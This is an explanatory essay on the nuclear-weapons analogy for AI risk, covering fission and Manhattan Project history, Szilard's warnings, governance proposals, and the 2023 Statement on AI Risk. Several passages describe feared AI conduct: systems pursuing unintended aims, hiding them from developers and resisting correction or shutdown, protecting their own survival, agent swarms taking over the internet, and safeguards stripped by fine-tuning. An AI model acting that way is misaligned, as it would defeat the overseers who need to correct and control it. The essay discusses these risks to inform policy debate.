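# The atomic bomb as a comparison for AI risk, and the May 2023 statement that named nuclear war

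## What is being compared with what

The nuclear comparison is any claim that artificial intelligence (AI) resembles nuclear weapons or nuclear energy, whether in how dangerous it is, how it works or how governments should control it. Scientists, company heads and officials have all made such claims. The most prominent came on 30 May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that set the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear record and found that they drew on quite different parts of it: some on the bomb, others on the safety rules of nuclear power stations, and others on a particular moment in Cold War diplomacy. Whether armed forces should let AI into the systems that detect a nuclear attack and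 transmit launch orders is a separate question, because it concerns AI's use inside nuclear forces rather than its likeness to them.

### From fission to the Non-Proliferation Treaty

In December 1938 two chemists in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, found that uranium bombarded with neutrons seemed to turn into much lighter elements. They sent the result to Lise Meitner, a physicist who had escaped Nazi persecution and was living in Sweden. She and her nephew Otto Frisch worked out that the uranium nucleus was splitting, a process they called fission. Nobody had anticipated it, according to the American Institute of Physics' *Nuclear Fission, 1938-1942*. By March 1939 measurements by teams in Paris and New York had shown that a splitting nucleus releases enough neutrons to split further nuclei in a chain reaction. This raised the prospect of a new source of power and a new kind of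 bomb.

The US government was slow to fund atomic research. By March 1940 President Franklin Roosevelt had received a letter, signed by Albert Einstein, warning him that Germany might build an atomic weapon, but the physicists Leo Szilard and Enrico Fermi were running experiments on $6,000 from a government committee. Roosevelt approved an American bomb in January 1942, and the US Army set up what became known as the Manhattan Project that June. The project employed 130,000 people at its peak and had spent $2.2 billion by the end of the war, according to the US Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project Background Information and Preservation Work*. The National Park Service dates the first test explosion, at the Trinity site in New Mexico, to 16 July 1945, less than seven years after the Berlin experiment.

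Three weeks later, on 6 August, the United States dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima, and on 9 August it dropped a plutonium bomb on Nagasaki. Nobody knows exactly how many people died, because military records burned and whole families were killed, leaving no one to report the deaths. The Radiation Effects Research Foundation (RERF), which studies the survivors, estimates in its *Frequently Asked Questions about the Atomic-bomb Survivor Research Program* that 90,000 to 166,000 people died within two to four months in Hiroshima, a city of about 345,000, and 60,000 to 80,000 in Nagasaki.

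Some scientists had begun to think about control before the bomb existed. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) lists a July 1944 scheme by the Danish physicist Niels Bohr as the earliest. In June 1946 the United States offered the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear activities under an international authority. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed prohibiting the weapons first and settling the means of enforcement afterwards. Neither government changed its position, and the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* judges that the American plan was effectively dead by early 1947. Both countries continued their bomb programmes throughout. The Soviet Union tested its first weapon in 1949, and the arms race that followed took the world's stock to a peak of more than 70,000 warheads by the mid-1980s (L'Orient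 Today, *Monitor sees 'concerning' rise in deployed nuclear weapons*, 2026).

President Dwight Eisenhower took a more modest approach in his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the United Nations on 8 December 1953, proposing an international agency for the peaceful use of the atom. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) came into being in 1957. Under its statute, quoted in the IAEA's *History*, the agency must spread the benefits of atomic energy and ensure "so far as it is able" that its help serves no military purpose. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) came into force in 1970 and gave the agency a system of safeguards to run. Under the treaty's central bargain, most states forgo nuclear weapons while the five recognised nuclear powers work towards disarmament. According to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*,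 191 states have joined.

Nuclear governance has lasted for decades but is now weakening, which bears directly on whether AI policy should imitate it. Kevin Klyman and Raphael Piliero, two critics of the comparison, write in *AI and the A-bomb* (2024) that after 1945 the world managed to prevent the use and the spread of its deadliest weapons. No state has used one in war since Nagasaki, but the claim about spread is generous, since nine states now have them. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) estimated the total at 12,187 warheads in January 2026, with more than 2,000 of them on high alert. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) describes a poor outlook. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026, and in May the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended their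 third review conference in a row without an agreed final document. SIPRI also expects the long decline in the number of warheads to reverse in the coming years.

### The AI side

A modern AI model is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from a huge set of numbers. A computer adjusts these numbers step by step as it works through examples, a process called training. Programmers design the training but do not write the resulting behaviour as rules. Four terms recur when people compare such models with nuclear technology.

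A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time, whether or not it is dangerous. But some writers make danger part of the definition. Hatz, for instance, follows an earlier paper in reserving the term for highly capable models that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety.

*Compute* is the calculation done to train or run a model. Engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication. Frontier models need so much compute that developers depend on large numbers of specialised chips.

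*Model weights* are the numbers a model learns in training, saved as a file. Anyone who has the file and enough hardware can copy the model and run it without paying for the training again. Klyman and Piliero point out that it is also cheap to strip out the safeguards its makers put in by training the finished model a little further on harmful data. Nothing in the nuclear world corresponds closely to this. A thief who steals a kilogram of enriched uranium cannot copy it, and its owner can notice that it is missing.

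*Superintelligence* means an AI system that outperforms humans at practically every intellectual task. It goes further than artificial general intelligence (AGI), a looser term that usually means an AI with roughly human-level abilities. People who compare AI to the atomic bomb are often thinking of superintelligence, which is still a forecast.

The most familiar way software could kill people on the scale of a nuclear weapon is misuse, in which the AI does what its user wants and the user intends harm. A model that helps chemists design a drug could help a terrorist make a nerve poison, and a model that writes code could help someone attack a power grid or a hospital network.

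The fear about loss of control is that a very capable AI system might pursue aims its developers did not intend, hide this from them or resist correction, and do so skilfully enough that people could no longer stop it. Developers shape a model's behaviour through training, but they cannot tell just by inspecting its weights what it will do in a new situation. Nuclear weapons can go off by accident, and a false alarm can start a war, but the weapons do not pursue aims of their own. Nuclear history therefore offers less guidance on loss of control than on the other ways AI might cause mass death, though this is the one writers most often connect with human extinction.

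The remaining fear concerns war. If governments believe that the leader in AI will dominate the rest, they may cut short their safety tests to stay ahead, or attack a rival before it pulls away. Stafford and colleagues, whose research Hatz describes, modelled such a race by combining features of nuclear rivalry and patent competition. They found that the race is especially dangerous when the competitors are closely matched, and that spending on safety can raise the overall risk because it encourages developers to release less mature systems sooner. The deaths in such a war could come from conventional or nuclear weapons, without AI killing anyone directly.

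These fears differ in scale as well as in cause. A poison attack that killed a hundred thousand people would be comparable with Hiroshima but far short of human extinction. The phrase "as dangerous as nuclear weapons" can refer to harm on either scale.

The meaning of the comparison can also depend on which AI and which year of nuclear history a speaker has in mind. Several works in Hatz's review use the years from 1938 to 1945, when physicists could see that a bomb was possible but nobody had one, as a parallel for a time when researchers expect much more powerful AI soon. In that parallel, today's frontier models correspond to early fission experiments and superintelligence to the bomb. Later works tend to draw on the IAEA, the NPT and the arms control treaties, which all dealt with a weapon that everyone had already seen in use. Hatz suggests that the shift reflects how fast AI has advanced.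 Because of it, two people can easily misunderstand each other if one is talking about 1939 and the other about 1970.

### Three claims in one comparison

Someone who says that AI is like nuclear weapons may be making one or more of three claims: that AI could do as much harm, that it works or is developing in a similar way, and that governments should control it in a similar way. People often move from one claim to another without noticing, but each needs its own evidence, and a person can hold any one of them without the others.

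Klyman and Piliero mainly accept the comparison of danger. They list catastrophic risk among the things that nuclear weapons and AI have in common, though they note that AI has not yet caused mass deaths. They also concede an important similarity in that both technologies depend on scarce physical inputs, enriched uranium or plutonium for a bomb and advanced chips for a large model. Otherwise they mostly see differences. A country can run a nuclear power station without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium, so inspectors can watch for those steps, but no similar line separates a helpful AI model from a harmful one. AI developers are also mostly private. By Klyman and Piliero's count, firms produced 51 notable AI models in 2023 and governments produced two.

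So they reject the governance claim, though they accept that AI can be dangerous. They think copying nuclear rules "will not succeed in preventing the most dangerous applications" of advanced models. They would rather restrain what states do with AI than restrict access to the technology, and they cite the 2015 pledge by Barack Obama and Xi Jinping not to steal intellectual property by hacking. But they still want the United States and China to share safety technology, as the Americans once shared with the Soviet Union the electronic locks that prevent unauthorised use of a warhead.

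The philosopher Toby Ord, who studied how the atomic bomb was developed, makes an argument that relies on likeness without the other two claims. Soviet spies got through the Manhattan Project's security. Ord infers, in Hatz's summary, that even an AI project as well guarded as the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos would leak its key ideas, so rivals would stay close behind and developers could not count on a long quiet period at the end to make a powerful system safe. Developers should therefore do the safety work earlier. The argument is about how competition affects secret technical projects. Ord takes the danger from AI very seriously, but a reader could accept every step while thinking that the worst AI accident would be far smaller than a nuclear war and that an international inspectorate would waste money.

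The governance claim can also stand by itself, most easily when the model is the nuclear power station. Regulators of nuclear power expect an operator to show that a plant is safe enough, rather than waiting for someone else to prove it dangerous. Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, whose work Hatz also covers, want AI developers to bear the same burden of proof by demonstrating that certain risks stay below limits fixed in advance. Someone can support that rule without believing that AI could kill millions or that training a model resembles splitting uranium. The research on domestic regulation in Hatz's review draws on aviation, medicines and finance as readily as nuclear power, which suggests that the useful part of the precedent is the rule about proof and has little to do with nuclear technology itself.

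Each of these claims could be true without the others, but some policies depend on all of them. In 1946 American planners wanted an international body to own the world's dangerous nuclear facilities, and a few scholars have revived the idea for advanced AI. States would have to give up a great deal of sovereignty to such a body, which is hard to justify unless the danger is extreme. The body would also have to control something that rivals cannot easily make or copy, so the plan depends on chips resembling uranium in this respect and on keeping model weights from leaking. Requiring companies to show that their models are safe is easier to justify, because it takes only a serious hazard and a competent regulator. Evidence that AI spreads more easily than bomb material therefore weakens the case for the international body but barely affects the case for the safety requirement. That evidence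 also does not make AI any less dangerous, and if the critics are right that nobody can contain AI as governments have tried to contain the bomb, people who already fear it have more reason to worry.

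## How the bomb became the standard comparison for AI

The nuclear comparison reached AI largely through a story about physicists who foresaw the bomb, warned governments, helped to build it and then argued against using it. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who did all of these things, is the central figure in many of the versions AI writers tell.

### Szilard's chain reaction

On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, then the leading nuclear physicist, told a scientific meeting in Leicester that hopes of drawing power from the atom were "moonshine". Reports of his wording differ. In one he limited the claim to the means and knowledge then available, while in another he doubted that anyone would ever control atomic energy well enough to make it pay. Szilard, who had left Germany that spring after Hitler took power, read about the speech in a London newspaper. He was crossing a street near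 Russell Square when he realized that an element that emitted two neutrons for each one it absorbed could sustain a chain reaction. The historian Richard Rhodes, in *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* (1986), dated the idea to the day after Rutherford's speech, but Szilard remembered only that it came to him in August, September or October.

He knew of no element that behaved this way, but he had some idea of what would follow if one existed, because the year before he had read *The World Set Free*, a novel by H. G. Wells in which atomic bombs destroy the world's major cities. In 1934 he applied for a British patent on the chain reaction, which he later assigned to the Admiralty to keep it secret. He said afterwards that he wanted secrecy because he had read Wells. In *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* (2014), Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, suggested to the researcher Katja Grace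 that Szilard may also have hoped the government would pay for experiments, since its security and technical officials would have to examine a secret patent closely, but the government did not pay for any.

The patent was also much weaker than its reputation. On his Nuclear Secrecy Blog, Wellerstein concludes that it described no bomb and hardly even a reactor. In Szilard's main example, carbon and beryllium passed neutrons back and forth, so that each reaction set off only one more. The scheme also needed a particle made of two neutrons, which nobody had observed. Wellerstein thinks an official in 1934 could reasonably have taken Szilard for a crank. In December 1938, the month Hahn and Strassmann found fission, Szilard wrote to withdraw the patent, and on 26 January 1939 he had to reinstate it by telegram, according to a note in his *Reminiscences*.

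Szilard had been thinking about chain reactions for five years, and fission was the reaction he had been missing. He saw at once that he should look for spare neutrons. In March 1939 he ran one of the New York experiments that detected them, and he later wrote that he had little doubt that night that the world was heading for grief.

### What the early warning achieved

Szilard's reputation for foreseeing a disaster and making it less likely appeals to people trying to do the same for AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, asked Grace to check whether he deserved the reputation. Her 72-page study appeared in October 2015. MIRI listed her conclusions in *New report* (2015) and noted that nobody had vetted them separately. Grace credits Szilard with several correct predictions, including that a chain reaction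 could produce a bomb thousands of times more powerful than any existing one. But his patent did not keep the technology secret or bring it to the military's attention.

Szilard's campaign for secrecy was more successful at first. He persuaded physicists in the United States, Britain and Denmark not to publish on chain reactions. In France, Frédéric Joliot-Curie refused, and published a figure of 3.5 neutrons per fission. That was too high by about one, but a chain reaction needs only slightly more than one neutron per fission. Grace concludes that Joliot-Curie's paper caused several world powers to start weapons programmes. She still thinks Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project somewhat, though it fell far behind the American one for unrelated reasons. Wellerstein told Grace that the campaign's lasting effect was on the physicists, who set up their first serious system for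 reviewing papers on security grounds. That system later became part of the Manhattan Project's secrecy.

The Einstein letter, which Szilard drafted, has a much bigger reputation. In it, Einstein told Roosevelt that a chain reaction in uranium was almost certainly within reach. Physics World's *Leo Szilard* dates the letter to 2 August 1939 and repeats the usual view that it eventually led to the Manhattan Project. Grace finds that the letter did alert Roosevelt and prompt him to set up a committee on uranium, but that the committee does not appear to have caused the later acceleration of the American programme.

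According to Wellerstein, the Americans had concluded by about 1941 that a bomb was probably too difficult to justify the effort. British scientists had concluded the opposite and sent a report saying so, but the chairman of the American committee failed to pass it on. A British emissary came to find out what had happened to the report and won over Vannevar Bush, a senior science administrator, who then took control of the research and sped it up. Wellerstein doubts that the timing of the bomb would have changed much if Szilard and Einstein had never written. He admits that this is speculation and that he puts the point more strongly than most historians do.

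Grace's study gives limited comfort to people who hope that early warnings will make AI safer. Szilard was right years ahead of almost everyone, and his foresight prepared him to act when fission was discovered, but one colleague's refusal largely ended his attempt to slow things down. The British warning was the one that changed events, and it hastened the bomb. Szilard also helped hasten it. The Nuclear Museum gives him part of the credit for the first reactor, which started up in Chicago in December 1942, because he designed its uranium lattice and helped solve a problem with impure graphite.

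### The scientists who objected

Many of the physicists joined the project because they mistakenly feared that Germany was ahead. *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb* (Byers, 2002) describes how that fear faded as the war turned against Germany in 1943 and gave way to concern about what would come after the war. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist with the British team at Los Alamos, left the project at the end of 1944 after learning that the Germans had abandoned their effort. Historians usually name him as the only scientist who resigned for reasons of conscience.

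Most of those who objected stayed and tried to influence how the government used the weapon. In June 1945 a committee of seven scientists in Chicago, chaired by James Franck and including Szilard, urged the government to demonstrate the bomb in an uninhabited place rather than drop it on Japan without warning. The Franck Report predicted that a surprise attack would set off an arms race and destroy the trust needed for international control. A scientific panel that included Enrico Fermi and J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, replied that it saw no acceptable alternative to military use. Wellerstein, though sceptical about the 1934 patent, thinks Szilard, Bohr and Bush "truly were visionary" about the arms race. They understood that if one country suddenly had such a weapon, others would set out to acquire it.

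Ten years later, after both superpowers had tested thermonuclear devices, the philosopher Bertrand Russell organised the Russell-Einstein Manifesto, a public appeal that he released in London on 9 July 1955. Its eleven signatories included Einstein, who signed it shortly before his death, and Rotblat. The manifesto warned that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race, and it called on governments to settle their disputes peacefully. It led to the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed arms control. AI researchers later used the same method, a public warning about human extinction signed by eminent scientists.

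### From physics to AI

Alan Turing likened a mind to an atomic pile in 1950, but the comparison gained much wider public attention in 2014. That summer Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, published *Superintelligence*. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015) reviewed the book as a study of future AI and the risks it may pose to civilisation. Bostrom's book noted that the United States did not use its four-year monopoly on atomic bombs to take over the world, and asked whether the first group to build a superintelligence would show the same restraint.

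Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, recommended the book on Twitter on 3 August 2014, writing, "We need to be super careful with AI. Potentially more dangerous than nukes" (Pasick, 2014, *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes*). Users shared and favourited the post thousands of times, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Elon Musk*. Musk was comparing the size of the dangers, and he gave no argument for the claim in the post. At a festival in Texas in March 2018, he dropped "potentially" and called AI far more dangerous than nuclear weapons.

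In *Of myths and moonshine*, Stuart Russell (2014), a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of a leading AI textbook, answered colleagues who thought human-level AI was too far off to worry about. He compared Rutherford's speech with Szilard's idea of the following day and argued that only hours may separate an expert's declaration that something is impossible from the insight that makes it possible. According to *Stuart Russell argues for a new approach to AI risk* (2014), published by CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, he said he needed only a convincing argument for a "more-than-infinitesimal possibility" that AI would end the world, not proof. The next year he told the journal *Science* that unlimited intelligence, like unlimited energy, seems wonderful until one considers the risks.

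Russell retold the Rutherford story with the political scientist Allan Dafoe in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, published in MIT Technology Review. They wrote that detailed designs for reactors and weapons followed a few years later. This version makes the jump from impossible to possible look much quicker than it was, since Szilard's idea became workable only with the discovery of fission five years later. One famous mistake also cannot show how often experts are wrong when they dismiss a technology.

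The weaker lesson, that an eminent scientist's disbelief is poor protection, holds up, and Rutherford was not the only sceptic. Windows on Theory's *Reflections on “Making the Atomic Bomb”* (2023) quotes an April 1942 letter to Stalin in which the Soviet physicist Georgi Flerov said the main argument against uranium was that success would be too good to be true.

*When Leo Szilard Saw the Future* retells the Szilard story on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence would kill everyone. It includes an early 1939 exchange between Fermi and the physicist Isidor Rabi. Fermi considered a chain reaction a "remote possibility". When Rabi asked what he meant, Fermi said ten percent, and Rabi answered that ten percent is not remote if we may die of it. The exchange shows that two people can agree on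 a probability and still disagree about whether to act on it. This may be the most useful part of the Szilard story for AI, because it does not depend on the physicists having been right.

### Company heads as physicists

By then some of the people building AI were comparing themselves with the physicists who built the bomb. In 2019 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, paraphrased Oppenheimer to a *New York Times* reporter, saying that technology happens because it is possible, and noted that he and Oppenheimer share a birthday. The newspaper printed the exchange in March 2023, after ChatGPT had made Altman famous. When the film *Oppenheimer* opened that July, its director, Christopher Nolan, said that leading AI researchers were calling the present their "Oppenheimer moment". Altman complained on Twitter that the film had missed its chance to inspire a generation of children to become physicists.

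People in the industry still use the film *Oppenheimer* to argue about who is responsible for a technology. Erik Torenberg of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opens *AI's Oppenheimer Moment* (2026) with the scene in which Oppenheimer tells President Truman that he has blood on his hands, and Truman scornfully replies that people care who dropped the bomb, not who built it. Mint's *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* objects to the comparison for a different reason. The US government started the bomb project, oversaw it and controlled the technology afterwards, whereas Altman runs a company. The head of an AI company has much more say over releasing a product than Oppenheimer had over using the bomb, which was the government's decision.

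Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has compared himself with the physicist Szilard and recommends Rhodes's book to his employees, according to a 2026 essay that Digi24's *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA* credits to the American magazine *Foreign Affairs*. The version of the essay printed by the news site Minval doesn't date the comparison or the recommendation. In *We Don’t Let Companies Own Nuclear Weapons. Why AI?* (2026), Ivo Daalder, a former American ambassador to NATO, summarises an essay in which Amodei wrote that the most powerful AI systems may soon be less like aeroplanes or cars, which inspection and engineering standards can keep safe, and more like nuclear material that someone could turn into a weapon. Daalder argues that if the danger is comparable, governments should control AI as they control nuclear technology.

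Rhodes's book has also found readers outside Anthropic. *Notes on Dark Sun* attributes part of its popularity to *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 series of essays by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, which predicted and promoted a new Manhattan Project for AI. *Notes on Dark Sun* instead recommends Rhodes's later history of the hydrogen bomb. In the period that book covers, American physicists already had a powerful technology and were scaling it up in competition with a communist rival, while secrets leaked and a shortage of computing power held them back. Readers who start with that history will think more about managing a race already under way than about lone scientists with a warning.

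By 2026 officials were also using the comparison. The *Foreign Affairs* essay names CIA director John Ratcliffe as one of them, without quoting him, and mentions Altman's frequent references to the IAEA. Specialists in nuclear policy had begun to object. In September, *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) argued that nuclear analogies were misdirecting AI policy. In October, the podcast *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (LaRoche and Panda, 2026) asked why the leading figures in AI use this analogy so often.

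### Why the bomb's builders went on

Many people at the leading AI companies believe that superintelligence might destroy civilisation, yet they continue to work on it. Roberto Tallarita, a law professor at Harvard, searched Rhodes's book for the reasons the physicists kept working on the bomb. In *Why would anyone build it?* (Tallarita, 2026), published in November, he found that several of those reasons sound much like what AI developers say now.

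One reason for building the bomb was that the discovery seemed inevitable. Oppenheimer said that scientists find the deep things in science "because it was possible to find them". Altman said something similar in 2019. Another reason was that the enemy would build the bomb anyway. In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two physicists in Birmingham, wrote that Britain might find the weapon unsuitable because it would kill so many civilians. They added that Germany might be developing it and that the best answer was the threat of a similar weapon. James Chadwick, who discovered the neutron, realised in the spring of 1941 that some country would build a bomb. He started taking sleeping pills and said in 1969 that he had not missed a night since.

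Tallarita also describes people who understood the danger but could not quite believe in it. In 1904 the chemist Frederick Soddy told an audience that whoever controlled the energy inside the atom could destroy the earth, but he did not expect this to happen. Tallarita recognises the same attitude in himself. He read Bostrom in 2015 and has warned his friends about AI ever since, but the thought that it might kill everyone has not changed how he lives. His essay also includes national prestige as a motive, though prestige explains why governments wanted the bomb better than it explains why individual physicists worked on it.

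From these parallels he concludes that if superintelligence is feasible, somebody will very probably build it. The nuclear record supports this less firmly than he suggests. Chadwick may have been right that some country would have made a bomb sooner or later, but the bomb of 1945 depended on decisions that could have gone the other way. The Americans had nearly set the idea aside in 1941, and when Bush pushed for full production in 1942, he relied on an estimate of $400 million, about a fifth of the eventual cost. Ord (2022) gives many examples of countries that failed to meet one of the scientific, engineering or political requirements for a bomb. Rotblat's case is also a problem for the argument about the enemy, because it shows that this reason can lose its force when the facts change.

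### Precedent or flattery

The comparison may appeal simply because nothing else in history fits as well. Analysts have also likened AI to electricity and the Industrial Revolution, as Gibbons notes, but neither began with scientists who expected their own work to threaten civilisation. In the 2014 interview, Grace asked Wellerstein for other cases in which people had predicted a problem many years ahead and done something useful about it. He offered nuclear-tipped rockets and the hydrogen bomb, but said people had done little about the rockets except invest in them. The choice of precedent also depends on what people fear. Hatz finds that nuclear models dominate proposals about global catastrophe, whereas the European Union's AI Act borrows from product safety law.

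One rival precedent is the 1975 meeting at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists agreed on limits for gene-splicing experiments after some of them had voluntarily paused their work. They acted before anyone was hurt, which makes Asilomar closer than Los Alamos to what people worried about AI hope to achieve. But the dangers turned out to be much smaller than the biologists had feared, and no government believed that its survival depended on getting ahead in gene-splicing. The bomb is still the closer match for someone who expects a catastrophe and a race between states.

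The less charitable explanation is that the comparison flatters those who use it. It casts the head of a software company as a tragic figure at the centre of world history and implies that his product is tremendously powerful, which can help him raise money. Wellerstein's account of how people remember the bomb gives this explanation some support. He says popular histories put Szilard and Einstein at the centre because a lone visionary makes a better story, while historians pay more attention to the institutions that did the work and to administrators like Bush. Amodei raises large sums and directs a large organisation, so his job looks much more like Bush's than Szilard's.

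But flattery cannot explain why the comparison spread among people with nothing to gain from it. Grace used Szilard's story to test a hopeful belief and found that his warnings had achieved little. Daalder and Yudkowsky use nuclear history to argue that companies should not be free to do this work at all. Being compared with the makers of a weapon that killed more than a hundred thousand people is also a doubtful compliment. The precedent therefore seems the better explanation for the comparison's spread, though flattery may help explain which physicists the company heads choose and how much of the story they leave out.

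Comparisons between AI and the bomb may leave out how the physicists treated their worst fears. Homeland Security Newswire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* recalls that in 1942 some of them wondered whether an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and that Hans Bethe and others calculated that it could not. It asks for the same discipline from Amodei, who warned in September 2026 that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over much of the internet within six to twelve months.

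Accounts of the Manhattan Project can also leave out that the physicists were free to refuse. Common Dreams' *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines*, an opinion essay from December 2026, draws the lesson from the project that scientists have considerable influence and a matching moral responsibility. Rotblat is the clearest example of a scientist who acted on that responsibility by leaving. Altman and Amodei have compared themselves with Oppenheimer and Szilard, who both stayed until the bomb was ready.

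## The May 2023 statement: its words, its signatories and its reception

Altman and Amodei both signed the *Statement on AI Risk*, which the Center for AI Safety published on 30 May 2023. The statement is a single sentence of 22 words, set between a short preamble and the list of signatories. In it, the signatories declare that reducing the danger of human extinction from AI "should be a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks", and they give pandemics and nuclear war as examples of such risks. This is a weaker claim than that AI is as dangerous as nuclear war, which is how many reporters read it.

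### What the signatories agreed to

Extinction is a much stronger word than catastrophe, because it means that every human being dies. David Krueger, a computer scientist then at Cambridge who helped to organise the statement, told the Associated Press that he saw many ways for AI to go badly, and that extinction caused by AI systems that get out of control had historically been the most controversial (O'Brien, 2023, *Experts*). The statement uses "extinction" only for AI and calls pandemics and nuclear war "societal-scale risks", a looser term that would include a disaster that killed millions and left billions alive. A signatory therefore need not believe that nuclear war could end the human species.

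The signatories also did not have to agree on how AI might kill everyone. Shortly before releasing the statement, the Center published an account of the views of Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal computer scientist who helped to develop the neural networks behind modern AI. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) summarises that account. Bengio expected AI systems to start pursuing goals in the real world, and he saw four ways in which those goals could conflict with people's interests. A malicious person could give the AI harmful instructions, or a well-meaning one could specify the goal badly. The AI could adopt intermediate goals that achieve its target but do too much harm. Further in the future, something like natural selection could favour systems that protect their own survival.

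Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, sent CBS MoneyWatch a different list of risks, according to *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI’s Threat to Humanity* (Bova, 2023). It included bioweapons deadlier than natural pandemics, dangerous misinformation on a global scale, and a growing dependence on AI that could make it hard to shut down. Misinformation would not kill everyone by itself, so even the statement's organiser listed lesser harms alongside extinction risks.

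How much priority a danger deserves depends on more than how likely it is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone sees a one in ten chance of a nuclear war that kills 500 million people, and a one in a hundred chance that AI kills all eight billion people. The war is ten times as likely, but the expected number of deaths is 50 million from the war and 80 million from AI. That person could sign the statement without thinking the two dangers equally likely. So could someone who thinks AI is the smaller danger but notices that governments have had treaties and inspectors for nuclear weapons for decades and almost nothing for AI.

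The word "alongside" also groups the dangers without ranking them. Krueger (2026), who proposed the statement, is no longer satisfied with this. He argues that reducing the risk of extinction ought to be an "overriding priority", because no other effort at resilience means anything if humanity dies out.

News reports often took this shared place on a list to mean that the risks were equal. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, reported in the *New York Times* that the signatories thought society should treat AI as a risk "on a par with" pandemics and nuclear wars. Bove (2023), in *Sam Altman and other technologists warn*, used almost the same phrase, and the trade publication CIO Dive described the signatories as "equating" the risks. The Decoder's *Existential risk* was closer to the statement's meaning, describing a call to take extreme AI risks as seriously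 as nuclear war, which makes no claim about how likely they are.

The journalists had some excuse, because the organisers themselves described the risk of extinction from AI as "on Scale with Nuclear War" in the headline of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). Many people will also take a list that includes both AI and nuclear war to mean that the two are about equally bad, even though its grammar doesn't imply this. Critics who reject the comparison of danger therefore have a fair complaint against the press release, but a weaker one against the statement itself.

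### How the Center gathered the names

Krueger proposed a single sentence instead of a longer letter so that more people could agree to it. Hendrycks told Roose that a menu of thirty possible policies would have diluted the message. The Center first showed the text to a few eminent researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of neural networks. Hinton had left Google that month to speak more freely about the dangers of AI. The text then reached several of the big AI companies, where some employees added their names. The Center verified signatories by email or through personal contact.

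According to the preamble, the Center wanted to open up discussion and create "common knowledge" of how many experts took the most severe risks seriously. In game theory, a fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. Hendrycks believed many researchers were worried but had said so only in private, which left even people in the field thinking there were just a handful of "doomers". Krueger said colleagues used to mock his concerns. He thought some scientists kept quiet for fear of seeming to claim that AI was conscious or magical, though he believed an AI system did not need to be self-aware to threaten humanity.

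A list of names suits this purpose well, since people find it easier to voice a private worry once several hundred respected people have voiced it. The list is much weaker evidence that the worry is correct. The statement showed that many experts believed the threats from AI were real. Connor Leahy, who runs the London AI company Conjecture and signed the statement, went further when he told the Australian broadcaster ABC that the statement showed it was common knowledge "that the threats from AI are real", as Vincent reported in *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*.

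The preamble may have changed slightly since publication. On the day it was published, DW quoted it as describing the difficulty of voicing concerns about some of "AI's most severe risks", while the current version has "advanced AI's". DW's quotation already includes "advanced" two sentences later, so the Center added at most one word, and the difference may only be a copying slip. The word fits what the organisers meant. Hendrycks told the Associated Press that nobody was saying GPT-4 or ChatGPT posed this kind of danger, and that the aim was to deal with the risks before they arrived.

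Nuclear history is far more prominent in Hendrycks's interviews and his comments in the press release than in the statement itself. He said that people needed to have the conversations that nuclear scientists had before the bomb existed, and he compared the signatories with scientists in the 1930s who told others to be careful. He told ABC that the world should recognise that an AI arms race is dangerous, just as it recognises that a nuclear arms race is bad. He also gave a reason for hope: "The world has successfully cooperated to mitigate risks related to nuclear war." He said that AI needed the same level of effort.

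These remarks add claims about how the technology is developing and how governments should control it, which signatories had not endorsed. The parallel with the 1930s is also awkward, because the caution Szilard urged was secrecy, and his campaign soon broke down. The point about cooperation is better supported, but most of that cooperation came after an arms race had begun, and New START has expired since Hendrycks spoke, which makes his word "successfully" harder to defend.

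### Who signed and who did not

On the first day Bove counted more than 300 signatories. Roose gave a figure of more than 350, as did Goudarzi (2023) in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a magazine founded by Manhattan Project scientists. The Center for AI Safety now publishes the names without a total, but it seems to have added some since. In the current list, the philosopher Peter Singer and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, appear between names that were next to each other on 31 May (Center for AI Safety, 2023).

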